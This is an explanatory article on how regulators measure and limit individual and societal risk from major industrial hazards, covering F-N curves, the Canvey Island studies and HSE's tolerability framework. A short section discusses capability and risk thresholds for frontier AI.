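# Individual and societal risk limits from major industrial hazards, and their use for AI

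## What the limits measure: one person's risk, accidents with many deaths, and F-N curves

Regulators accept that chemical plants, fuel depots and nuclear power stations can never be perfectly safe, and some set numerical limits on two kinds of risk from them. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a site kills a particular person, such as someone who lives nearby. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. Britain and the Netherlands have used figures for both for decades. Their figures apply to a whole site, so the risks from fire, explosion and toxic gas all count towards the same limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on industrial limits of this kind to ask how much risk frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, should accept.

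### Hazard, scenario, frequency and risk

Engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though the words mean much the same in ordinary English. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992), a glossary from the British Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines a hazard as a physical situation with the potential to harm people, property or the environment. A tank of chlorine is therefore a hazard even if it never leaks.

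A scenario is one route from the hazard to the harm. For example, a pipe of a certain width breaks, a light wind carries the gas towards a housing estate, and some number of people die. The frequency of a scenario is the average number of times a year it is expected to happen. Nobody can observe a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year at a single plant, so analysts estimate it from the failure rates of valves, pipes and operators. For events this rare, the frequency almost equals the probability that the event happens at least once in a year. Even a frequency of 0.001 a year gives a probability of 0.0009995.

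People have disagreed about what "risk" means. Jones and the working party behind the glossary wanted it to mean only the likelihood of a specified event. Otherwise, one person can call a plant "high risk" because an accident there could be severe, while another calls it "low risk" because accidents there are rare. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a policy statement by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the word for the chance and the consequences taken together. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2012) notes that process engineers usually multiply the two. The disagreement matters less for the regulators' two measures, because both fix the consequence in advance (this person dies, or at least 100 people die) and leave only its likelihood to be stated.

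An invented site will serve for the rest of the arithmetic. It has four hazards, each with one scenario:

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| Pipeline rupture | 5 in 100,000 | 60 |
| Toxic release | 1 in 100,000 | 200 |

A quantitative risk assessment uses a table like this, with far more rows. The assessment lists accident scenarios, gives each a frequency and a consequence, and adds them up.

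### The risk to one person

HSE describes how analysts calculate an individual's risk. They first estimate how likely each important kind of plant failure is, including failures by the people who design and run the plant. They then work out how much gas, fuel or radioactivity would escape and what it would do to a hypothetical person at a particular spot, taking into account the weather and whether the person is indoors. At a coastal site, for example, the wind may well blow the cloud out to sea. Finally, they add up the chances of harm from all the significant causes.

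Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, write the last step as a formula. For a place with map coordinates (x, y),

IR(x, y) = Σ λᵢ × Pr(death at (x, y) | Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is an accident of type i, λᵢ is its yearly frequency, and the second factor is the chance that such an accident kills a person standing at that place. Suppose a house stands some way from the invented site. The fire cannot reach it. The explosion and the pipeline rupture would each kill someone there one time in ten, and the toxic release three times in ten, since the wind has to blow the right way. The contributions are then 10, 5 and 3 in a million a year, and the individual risk at the house is 18 in a million, or about 1 in 56,000. That is well inside the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. An operator cannot get under such a ceiling by showing that each hazard is small by itself, because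 the formula has no term for the cause of death.

The person in this formula is hypothetical and stays at the spot day and night, all year, without shelter. Individual risk of this sort is therefore a property of the place. *Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), points out that it takes no account of actual exposure or population. That makes it convenient for planners, who can join places of equal risk into contours on a map and keep houses and schools outside the inner ones. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026) sets out the method for Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection. From 1 January 2027, Norwegian regulations will require the country's roughly 200 major accident establishments to present their risk in this form.

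To find the risk to a person who moves about, an analyst weights the risk at each place by the time the person spends there and adds up the results. Someone who spends 14 hours a day in the house above and the other ten out of range faces 14/24 of the house's 18 in a million, or 10.5 in a million. Baybutt considers this arguably the better measure but too laborious to calculate for everyone, so analysts use a few hypothetical, typical people, such as a plant operator with a set working pattern. Baybutt reports that HSE also prefers hypothetical people because, if the calculation followed real workers, a company could lower every figure by rotating staff through a dangerous post without making the post safer. The Dutch rules instead use the risk at a fixed location. Baybutt finds this sensible for the public, because nobody controls where the public goes and the figure for a location is the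 most that anyone there could face.

### Why individual risk is not enough

HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. To use invented numbers, suppose the shop stands where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a customer shops there for one hour a week, or one hour in 168. (HSE's planning figures measure the risk of a "dangerous dose", one that could kill susceptible people, but the calculation here treats that dose as fatal.) The customer's yearly risk is then about 1 in 17 million, lower than the 1 in 10 million that HSE gives for death by lightning. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would have no reason to object to the supermarket.

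Suppose that the whole risk at that spot comes from one kind of accident, which kills everybody in the building, and that the shop is open half of the time, 84 hours a week, with 300 people inside. Then an accident that kills 300 people has a frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year. Keeping the shop that full takes about 25,000 customers a week, each staying an hour, and each customer's risk is too small to notice. If the owner doubled the floor space and the number of people inside, the accident would kill 600, but each customer's individual risk would stay the same.

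HSE therefore assessed such buildings as equivalent numbers of houses. For planning purposes, it counted a shop with 100 people in it at peak times as ten houses.

Individual risk does not reflect the number of people exposed. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of the Dutch university's online textbook on risk, gives the example of a car with a technical fault that kills with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the fault causes one death in a century. With 10 million, it causes 100 deaths a year, though each driver's risk is the same. Individual risk also does not reflect whether the deaths come all at once, as in the supermarket example, or separately, as with the cars. HSE observes that people take one event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate accidental deaths. It suggests this is partly because a large accident raises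 questions about who was responsible for safety in a way that accidents to individuals do not.

Societal risk cannot replace individual risk either. The only occupant of a cottage beside a storage tank could face a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. No accident there could kill ten people, so a limit on large accidents would not apply, yet hardly anyone would call the arrangement fair. TU Delft links individual risk to equity, the concern that nobody should bear a disproportionate share, and societal risk to the total effect on the population. In a clause added in November 2015 to the 2010 edition of its document SR/15, the gas engineers' institution IGEM says that individual risk is about one person exposed to many events, and societal risk is about many people exposed to the same event.

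### Building an F-N curve

Accidents vary in size, so a single number cannot fully describe societal risk. Jones defines it as the relationship between frequency and the number of people who suffer a given level of harm, which engineers usually draw as an F-N curve. The curve plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people, against N.

To find F(N) for the invented site, pick a value of N, strike out every scenario that kills fewer people than that, and add the frequencies of the rest. All four scenarios kill at least one person, so F(1) is 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.00116. For ten or more deaths the fire drops out, and so on:

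| Deaths, N or more | Scenarios that count | F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 1.16 × 10⁻³ (about 1 in 860) |
| 10 | Explosion, pipeline, toxic release | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 6,250) |
| 50 | Pipeline, toxic release | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (about 1 in 16,700) |
| 100 | Toxic release | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |

The full curve is a staircase that descends to the right. It stays level at 1.16 × 10⁻³ up to 3 deaths, then drops to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ up to 30, 6 × 10⁻⁵ up to 60, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ up to 200, where it ends. Both axes are logarithmic because on linear axes most of the curve would lie too close to the bottom to read.

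Fire, explosion and poison gas share one curve because F(N) counts accidents by death toll, whatever the cause. The finished curve therefore doesn't show which step is the toxic release. Adding the scenarios' frequencies assumes that the scenarios are separate events. If the explosion could also burst the toxic tank, the analyst has to enter "explosion followed by release" as a fifth scenario, with its own frequency and a larger number of deaths.

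Baybutt describes a simpler alternative to the cumulative "N or more" curve, the f-N curve, which shows the frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths. One drawback is that it depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. If the analyst splits the explosion into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, with death tolls from 26 to 35, the f-N plot shows ten points that look harmless instead of one that looks worrying, although the cumulative frequency F(26) is still 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood against severity that many organisations use, have a related weakness. TU Delft notes that they generally leave out the cumulative effect of several possible events.

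An F-N curve counts deaths but no other harm. HSE mentions the 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso, Italy, which may have damaged many people's health but would not appear on an F-N graph of past accidents because it is not known to have killed anyone.

### Criterion lines and their slope

To turn the graph into a limit, a regulator draws a line on it and treats any curve that rises above the line as intolerable, or at least as something the operator must justify. The usual form of the criterion line is

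F = C/Nᵃ

C is the frequency the line allows for accidents with one or more deaths, so it sets the line's height. The exponent a is the line's downward slope on logarithmic axes. With a = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a = 2, as in the Dutch line for industrial sites, they must be a hundred times rarer. Some lines also have cut-offs, such as a number of deaths above which no frequency is acceptable.

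A site can exceed an F-N limit even when each of its hazards complies. On a line with C = 0.004 and a = 1, the limit at 3 deaths is 1.33 × 10⁻³, and the fire has a frequency of 1 × 10⁻³. At 30 deaths the limit is 1.33 × 10⁻⁴, and the explosion has a frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁴. The pipeline and the toxic release also pass when tested alone. But they too kill 30 or more people, so F for the whole site at 30 deaths is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. Baybutt therefore argues that a criterion for a single scenario has no meaning by itself, and that a company has to derive it by dividing up the allowance for the whole facility. The choice of facility boundary matters for the same reason. Baybutt notes that a company whose plant had twice the tolerable risk could in theory split it in two and comply without making anything safer.

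Steepening the line changes which hazard is the main problem. If C stays at 0.004 and a rises to 2, the toxic release, whose frequency was half the first line's limit at 200 deaths, is now 100 times the limit.

The slope, then, expresses how much worse a regulator considers many deaths in one accident than the same number spread over several. TU Delft calls a = 1 risk neutral and a = 2 risk averse, but Baybutt argues that a slope of 1 is already somewhat risk averse. He is right if accidents are compared by exact number of deaths, but not if they are grouped into wide bands. If F(N) = C/N, the frequency of accidents with *exactly* N deaths is C/N − C/(N+1) = C/(N(N+1)), which is nearly C/N² when N is large. Accidents with exactly 100 deaths must therefore be about 90 times rarer than those with exactly 10, though they kill only 10 times as many people. If accidents are instead grouped into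 bands of 10 to 99 deaths and 100 to 999, the line allows almost the same expected number of deaths from each band.

The mathematics doesn't determine C or a. One way to choose them is to look at the risks society already tolerates. According to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the same textbook, the best-known F-N graph comes from a petrochemical storage site on soft ground in Tokyo Bay. The engineers had to convince a regulator that the chance of an earthquake spilling the tanks into the bay was low enough, so they plotted the site's risk alongside the risks of other engineering works around the world.

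### Expected deaths per year

The expected number of deaths per year, which engineers call potential loss of life, is a cruder summary of the same table. It is the sum of every scenario's contribution, which is its frequency multiplied by its number of deaths. For the invented site, the fire, the explosion and the pipeline each contribute 0.003 and the toxic release contributes 0.002. The total is 0.011 deaths a year, or about one every 90 years on average.

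The same figure is hidden in the F-N curve: expected deaths equal the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 upwards. To see why, follow one scenario. The fire kills 3 people, so its frequency enters F(1), F(2) and F(3) and no others. It enters the sum three times, which is frequency times deaths. The toxic release enters 200 times. In general a scenario with n deaths and frequency f contributes n × f, and adding up all the scenarios gives expected deaths. Step by step along the staircase:

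- N from 1 to 3: 3 × 0.00116 = 0.00348
- N from 4 to 30: 27 × 0.00016 = 0.00432
- N from 31 to 60: 30 × 0.00006 = 0.0018
- N from 61 to 200: 140 × 0.00001 = 0.0014

The total is 0.011, which is the area under the curve, as TU Delft notes. This is true only on linear axes, and anyone who judges the area by eye on logarithmic axes will get it badly wrong.

The identity also shows that a criterion line with a = 1 caps expected deaths only if something else caps the size of the accident. A site whose curve ran exactly along such a line would have expected deaths of C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) a year, and that series grows without limit. With C = 0.004, expected deaths come to 0.03 a year if no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, and to nearly 0.06 if the worst could kill a million. With a = 2 and the same C, the series converges, and expected deaths stay below 0.0066 a year however large the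 worst accident.

Expected deaths also connect individual and societal risk. Haugen and Rausand show that they equal the individual risk at each place multiplied by the number of people there, added up over the map. In the supermarket example, 25,000 customers who each face a risk of 1 in 17 million a year give 0.0015 expected deaths a year, as does one accident in 200,000 years that kills 300 people. Baybutt points out that this figure does not distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones, so the invented fire and explosion score the same. Some regulators have accepted this limitation. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, made expected deaths, or potential loss of life, the preferred measure of societal risk because research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight.

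### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for AI

Frontier AI developers sort the dangers of their models into risk domains and assess each domain separately. In the three company policies that Koessler and colleagues examined in 2024, the domains included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy. The limits in those policies were capability thresholds, which require the developer to add safety measures once a model can do a certain thing, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, it might require that a model not raise the probability of cybercriminals doing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people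 want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to decide mainly by capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Skill in biology cannot be added to skill in hacking, so an F-N curve covering both domains would need estimates of how often accidents and attacks happen in each and how many people they kill. If someone could make those estimates, the frequencies could be added together, as they were for the fire and the toxic release.

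## Canvey Island: adding up the risks of neighbouring plants

Britain based the height of its criterion line on Canvey Island, an Essex community of about 33,000 people in the Thames estuary. In 1978 and again in 1981, HSE added up the risks of the oil, gas and chemical plants there.

The idea of such a line was older. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected to designing reactors against a "maximum credible accident", because no sharp boundary separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, crossed by a line with a slope of −1.5.

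Chemical plants became a political issue in 1974, after an explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire. Engineers there had found a crack in a reactor that was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, so they removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a bypass pipe. On 1 June the bypass failed and the escaping vapour exploded. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, the blast killed 28 workers and injured 36 more, and another 53 injuries were reported off the site. It happened on a Saturday, when the main office block was empty.

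Canvey's member of Parliament, Sir Bernard Braine, was already fighting permission for two new oil refineries on the island. Seven weeks after Flixborough, he held up the Commons overnight with what he called the longest back-bench speech for over a century. He worried about how many dangerous sites stood close together, and did not accuse the existing operators of carelessness. Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, reports a debate in which he quoted the Flixborough inquiry's finding that Nypro had been conscious of its responsibilities for safety, and accepted that the same might be true on Canvey.

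A public inquiry in early 1975 recommended withdrawing one refinery's permission. One of the inquiry's assessors also suggested studying all the area's risks together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would spread to another. Ministers asked for that study, and HSE commissioned it from the Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate. The Employment Secretary, Albert Booth, announced the result in June 1978 and said the study was the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

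### The 1978 totals

The study area was nine miles long and included Thurrock on the mainland. On Canvey itself, the team examined British Gas's methane terminal and two tank farms, owned by Texaco and by London and Coastal Oil Wharves. The mainland sites included oil refineries, a fertiliser plant and a factory that bottled liquefied petroleum gas. The team also counted dangerous cargoes moving by ship, road, rail and pipeline. It then repeated the calculations with the proposed new refineries for Occidental and United Refineries and the proposed extension to Mobil's refinery.

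In *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, Dunster, then HSE's deputy director general, lists the main dangers as large releases of ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, liquefied natural gas, liquefied petroleum gas and flammable liquids. One ammonia tank could hold about 14,000 tonnes, according to a written answer in Hansard (1978).

The team made a quantitative risk assessment of each activity, though some of the data did not exist. According to the report, for example, there were no detailed statistics on road tankers carrying pressurised gases. HSE told the team to err on the side of pessimism. Dunster thought it would be hard to argue that the team had exaggerated either the probabilities or the casualties by more than a factor of ten. Exaggerating both tenfold would still multiply the estimate of expected deaths by a hundred.

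A flow chart in *An example of HSE's assessment of major hazards* (1982) shows how a computer could do this kind of addition for a group of plants. For each combination of failure, weather class and wind direction, the program calculates how often the combination occurs, where the cloud might ignite and how many people it would harm. It adds each result to a table of cumulative frequencies. It repeats this for every unit in every plant, then prints one result for all the plants together.

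Dunster gives typical totals from the 1978 report, in chances per million per year:

| | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, existing plants | 530 | 130 |
| Individual risk, existing and proposed plants | 920 | 140 |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths, existing plants | 1,700 | 300 |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths, existing and proposed plants | 2,910 | 400 |

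The existing plants together therefore had a 1 in 590 chance each year of causing an accident on that scale, which the improvements would cut to 1 in 3,300. The improvements were mostly ordinary engineering, such as building higher containment walls around tanks, installing water sprays to dilute escaping hydrogen fluoride, emptying a gas pipeline and enforcing an eight-knot speed limit for ships. Adding up the risks also let the team work out how much each source contributed. British Gas's terminal accounted for about a third of the total from existing plants, both before and after the improvements.

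HSE concluded that the existing risk had to be reduced. It also concluded that once the companies had made the improvements, no plant need close and the new refineries could go ahead. In a Commons debate in August, Braine called the decision on the refineries "a lunatic conclusion" (Hansard, 1978). His constituents had just learned that they were in danger, and HSE was proposing to offset part of the promised reduction in risk by allowing two refineries they did not want. The totals partly support him. With the improvements in place, the proposed developments would raise individual risk only from 130 to 140 in a million, but they would make an accident with more than 1,500 deaths a third more likely. HSE compared the resulting chance of such an accident, 400 in a million, with the 1,700 in a million that Canvey already faced. On that comparison, the island would be much safer even with the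 refineries.

Braine also objected to averaging. According to the report, people in the area faced three times the risk of people elsewhere, and he argued that families next door to the methane terminal must face far more. Guy Barnett, the junior environment minister, replied that the team had assessed five places on Canvey, all fairly close to the installations. Braine's point about evacuation was stronger. Only two roads led off the island, and they met at a single roundabout. Yet he found almost nothing in the report about how people would behave in an emergency, beyond advice to stay indoors and shut the windows.

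### From a decision to a number

Critics of the first report focused on its method and the size of the risks it found, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work. HSE commissioned further work, and the second report, in 1981, used a revised method and found rather lower risks. The plants had also changed. British Gas held over 12,000 tons of liquefied petroleum gas at the time of the first report and expected to reduce this to about 3,000 by April 1979. Occidental had postponed its refinery indefinitely. The drop in estimated risk therefore cannot be attributed solely to the revised method or to the changes at the plants.

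The government announced its position between the two reports. In Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), Booth accepted HSE's assessment and its conclusions about the existing plants and the Mobil extension, but left the United Refineries project to a reopened inquiry. He did not give any frequency that the government considered tolerable. A general election followed, and in June 1979 the new Employment Secretary was still considering the report. In 1980, Dunster wrote that HSE had proposed no numerical criteria for accepting risks and dealt with most situations case by case.

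Regulators derived the number later from the government's decision to let the plants stay. The government had made that decision after years of argument, knowing roughly how dangerous the plants were, so regulators inferred that the remaining risk was about as much as society would tolerate. In *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, Williamson (1992), then Britain's chief inspector of explosives, describes the risks at Canvey as "judged just tolerable" after exceptionally searching technical and political scrutiny.

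A decision to let a plant continue shows that its risk was tolerable, but not that a slightly higher risk would have been intolerable. The only evidence that a higher risk was intolerable is HSE's view that the risk before improvements was too high. On the 1978 figures for existing plants, the limit therefore lay somewhere between 300 and 1,700 in a million for an accident with more than 1,500 deaths. Regulators chose the cautious end of that range by treating the improved risk as the limit.

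In its policy statement on nuclear power, HSE also drew on the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The Barrier's designers had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. From Canvey and the Barrier, HSE deduced that where society has little choice but to accept a major risk, it wants the chance below 1 in 1,000 a year and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. HSE called these "rough comparisons". It also compared the risk from a programme of nuclear reactors with the risk at Canvey. Connor's newspaper article *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported this comparison as the "Canvey factor".

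### The 1991 transport study

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised HSE's parent commission, used the anchor to draw lines on an F-N graph. Its 1991 study covered the transport of chlorine, ammonia, liquefied petroleum gas, petrol and explosives by road and rail, and the bulk handling in ports of dangerous cargoes other than explosives. The committee took a point from the second Canvey report, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and drew a line through it with a slope of −1, which is F = 0.1/N in the notation used earlier. The line allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100 years and one with 1,000 or more once in 10,000 years. The committee made no specific adjustment for public aversion to large accidents.

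The upper line applied to a single locality, such as one port and the people around it. Risks above it were intolerable, and risks below a parallel line a thousand times lower were negligible. Operators had to reduce risks between the two lines as far as was reasonably practicable. The invented site in the previous section would fall between the lines at every number of deaths, at least 20 times below the upper one.

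The committee also had to judge the risk for the whole country, to which many ports and routes contribute. It divided Canvey's risk by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled there and multiplied the result by the tonnage handled in all of Britain. This gave a third parallel line, the "national scrutiny level". If national risk came close to this line, Britain's trade in dangerous substances was about as dangerous per tonne as Canvey's, and the committee wanted a special study of whether operators had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

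The same scaling gives a scrutiny level for a single port. Suppose a port handles a fifth of Canvey's tonnage and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident with 500 or more deaths. Its risk is below the local limit of 1 in 5,000 but above its scrutiny level of 1 in 25,000. Per tonne, the port is two and a half times as dangerous as Canvey, and the reason should be investigated. For a port busier than Canvey, the scrutiny level is above the intolerable line and has no use.

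The committee could not decide whether the national scrutiny level, or any other level, should count as a national limit. The scrutiny level was scaled by tonnage, so it would rise with trade. If Britain handled 20 times as much as Canvey, the national level for 500 or more deaths would be 1 in 250 a year. If trade then doubled, the level would rise to 1 in 125, without anyone having decided that the country should accept twice as many disasters. Such a level can show whether an industry's risk is high for its size, but it does not limit the total risk. Similarly, in its planning advice, HSE had assessed more than 5,000 proposed developments near hazardous plants in 15 years without explicitly considering national societal risk. Each development added very little, but HSE acknowledged that, without control, they would eventually add significantly to the national total.

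The committee had to improvise further for roads and railways, because lorries and trains carry their hazards past many communities. It compared the risk from any one major route, or from the national trade in any one substance, with the Canvey line. This ensured that no community on a route would face more societal risk than Canvey did. It also compared the total road risk and the total rail risk, separately, with both the Canvey line and the national scrutiny level. HSE described the links between these tests and the original benchmark as "rather tenuous".

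Williamson shows how the analysts calculated the risk of transporting explosives. They split a representative road route into 28 sections and the loads into 11 sizes, which gave 308 combinations, each with its own frequency and number of deaths. There had been only one fatal explosives accident in transport in 40 years, so they estimated the effects of a blast partly from twelve V2 rocket attacks during the Second World War. The committee found that none of the risks in the whole study were intolerable and that few were negligible. It put explosives on road and rail in the middle band, where the operators had to reduce the risk.

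### 1,500 casualties, 500 deaths, 50 deaths

Accounts of the "Canvey criterion" all give a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year but differ on the number of victims. That number determines the height of any line drawn through the point. The last column below gives C, which sets that height, for a line with a slope of −1.

| Where the figure appears | Accident | Yearly frequency | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunster, on the 1978 report after improvements | More than 1,500 deaths | 1 in 3,300, or 1 in 2,500 with the proposed plants | 0.45 or 0.6 |
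| HSE's nuclear policy statement, main text | More than 1,500 casualties | About 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 if every casualty dies |
| The same statement's appendix, and Williamson, on the 1991 study | 500 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 |
| HSE's general criterion of 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |

The first two rows are estimates of the risk from the Canvey plants, and the last two are limits. HSE gave both 1,500 casualties and 500 deaths in the same 1992 document, at the same frequency. "Casualties" normally includes the injured, so the two figures would agree if one in three casualties died, but HSE does not give such a ratio, and Dunster's table counts all 1,500 as deaths. The origin of the 500 is clearer, because HSE traces it to the second Canvey report.

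HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 but applied it to accidents with 50 deaths instead of 500. This was ten times stricter than the 1991 line, which had allowed accidents with 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 500.

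## The UK Health and Safety Executive's limits for a whole site

HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year is part of a framework called the tolerability of risk, which HSE first drew up for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE did so in 1988, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and revised it in 1992 after another inquiry, at Hinkley Point. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the framework in principle to every hazard at work.

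HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control and reduces it further where possible. This differs from an "acceptable" risk, which people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is".

### Three regions

HSE draws the framework as a triangle with three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top. The benefits of an activity cannot normally justify them, so the operator must reduce the risk or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue it. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom, and are so small that the regulator does not usually ask for more precautions. Tolerable risks lie in between. An operator may take them if it assesses them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

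The regions combine three principles that regulators have also used separately. An equity-based rule sets a maximum risk to which anyone may be exposed, because everyone is held to have an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A utility-based rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A technology-based rule requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances.

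HSE found faults in equity-based, utility-based and technology-based rules. Equity-based rules can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based rules set no upper limit on the risk to one person, so a company could justify leaving a worker with a 1 in 20 chance of dying each year if protecting that worker cost enough. A technology-based rule would make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE therefore relies on equity for the upper limit and mainly on utility below it, and supplements both with technology-based standards.

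Outright bans are rare, but Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, in 1967 because nobody could reliably control workers' exposure to it.

### Limits on the risk to one person

| Boundary | Who it protects | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this | Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
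| Broadly acceptable below this | Both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that British workers already faced. In 1992 it judged that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, and noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lowest figure is close to the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not worry people enough to change their behaviour.

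The limit for the public applies to each large plant separately and covers all the risks that the plant poses to a neighbour. Someone living between two plants could therefore face a risk of nearly 2 in 10,000 a year without either plant exceeding its limit.

HSE insisted that the limit for workers apply to each individual, not to an average. Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE thought this useful only as a check for managers, because the average depends on who the operator counts. A plant with 100 workers at the 1 in 1,000 limit could lower its average to 1 in 5,000 by including 400 office staff who face almost no risk.

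In 2001, HSE said that the upper limits "rarely bite". It had based them on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries did much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and inland fishing, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These figures are averages for whole industries, so they do not show what the most exposed workers faced, which was HSE's objection to Barnes's proposal.

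HSE also found that public concern often determines how a risk is treated before the risk reaches the numerical limit. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heating, because they were endangering tenants to avoid a small cost.

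### Fifty deaths, and what counts as one site

Under HSE's societal criterion, derived from Canvey, a site's risk is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE meant this particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works whose operator wants to keep running it beside a housing estate.

The criterion applies to "a single major industrial activity", which a footnote defines as "an industrial activity from which risk is assessed as a whole". For example, if a chemical company runs several production and storage units on the same site, HSE counts them all as one activity. It does the same for the whole length of a long-distance pipeline, or of a railway used to move dangerous goods.

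The footnote applies the criterion to the sum of a site's hazards. Suppose a company has ten units on one site, each with a yearly chance of 5 in 100,000 of an accident that kills at least 50 people. The limit is 20 in 100,000, so each unit would pass alone, at a quarter of the limit. Together, the ten units have a frequency of 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is two and a half times the limit. Even five such units would exceed it. The company has to cut the total by 60%, but it may choose whether to close six units, make all ten safer or concentrate on whichever are cheapest to improve.

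The same rule limits the length of a pipeline. If each kilometre had a one in a million chance each year of an accident on that scale, the pipeline would reach the limit at 200 kilometres, even though no stretch was more dangerous than any other.

HSE's 2001 document gives only this one point on the F-N graph. In its later guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites, HSE drew a line through the point with a slope of −1, F = 0.01/N. On this line, the limit is once in 1,000 years for accidents with ten or more deaths and once in 50,000 years for those with 500 or more. HSE put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower. The invented site with the fire, explosion, pipeline and toxic release would be tolerable on this graph, though not by much. It comes closest to the limit at 30 deaths, where its frequency of 1.6 in 10,000 a year is about half the limit.

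HSE called all these figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". It was most cautious about the societal criterion, which it considered directly applicable only to major industrial installations. It warned that the figure might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. One difficulty is that there is no agreed way to weigh different deaths, for example a child's against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against one from a less dreaded cause.

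HSE also believed that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk at all, however unlikely they are. A sloping line needs a cut-off to reflect this. If extended far enough, the line F = 0.01/N would permit an accident that killed a million people, as long as it was expected no more than once in 100 million years.

### The duty below the limit

Even when an operator meets the limits, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires it, as an employer, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats this as the same test as ALARP. The employer must pay for a precaution unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

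Inspectors start from good practice, meaning the precautions in regulations, official codes and recognised standards. HSE expects these as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes. The operator must then look for further measures and adopt all that are reasonably practicable. It may not choose a much cheaper but less protective option if it could reasonably afford the better one.

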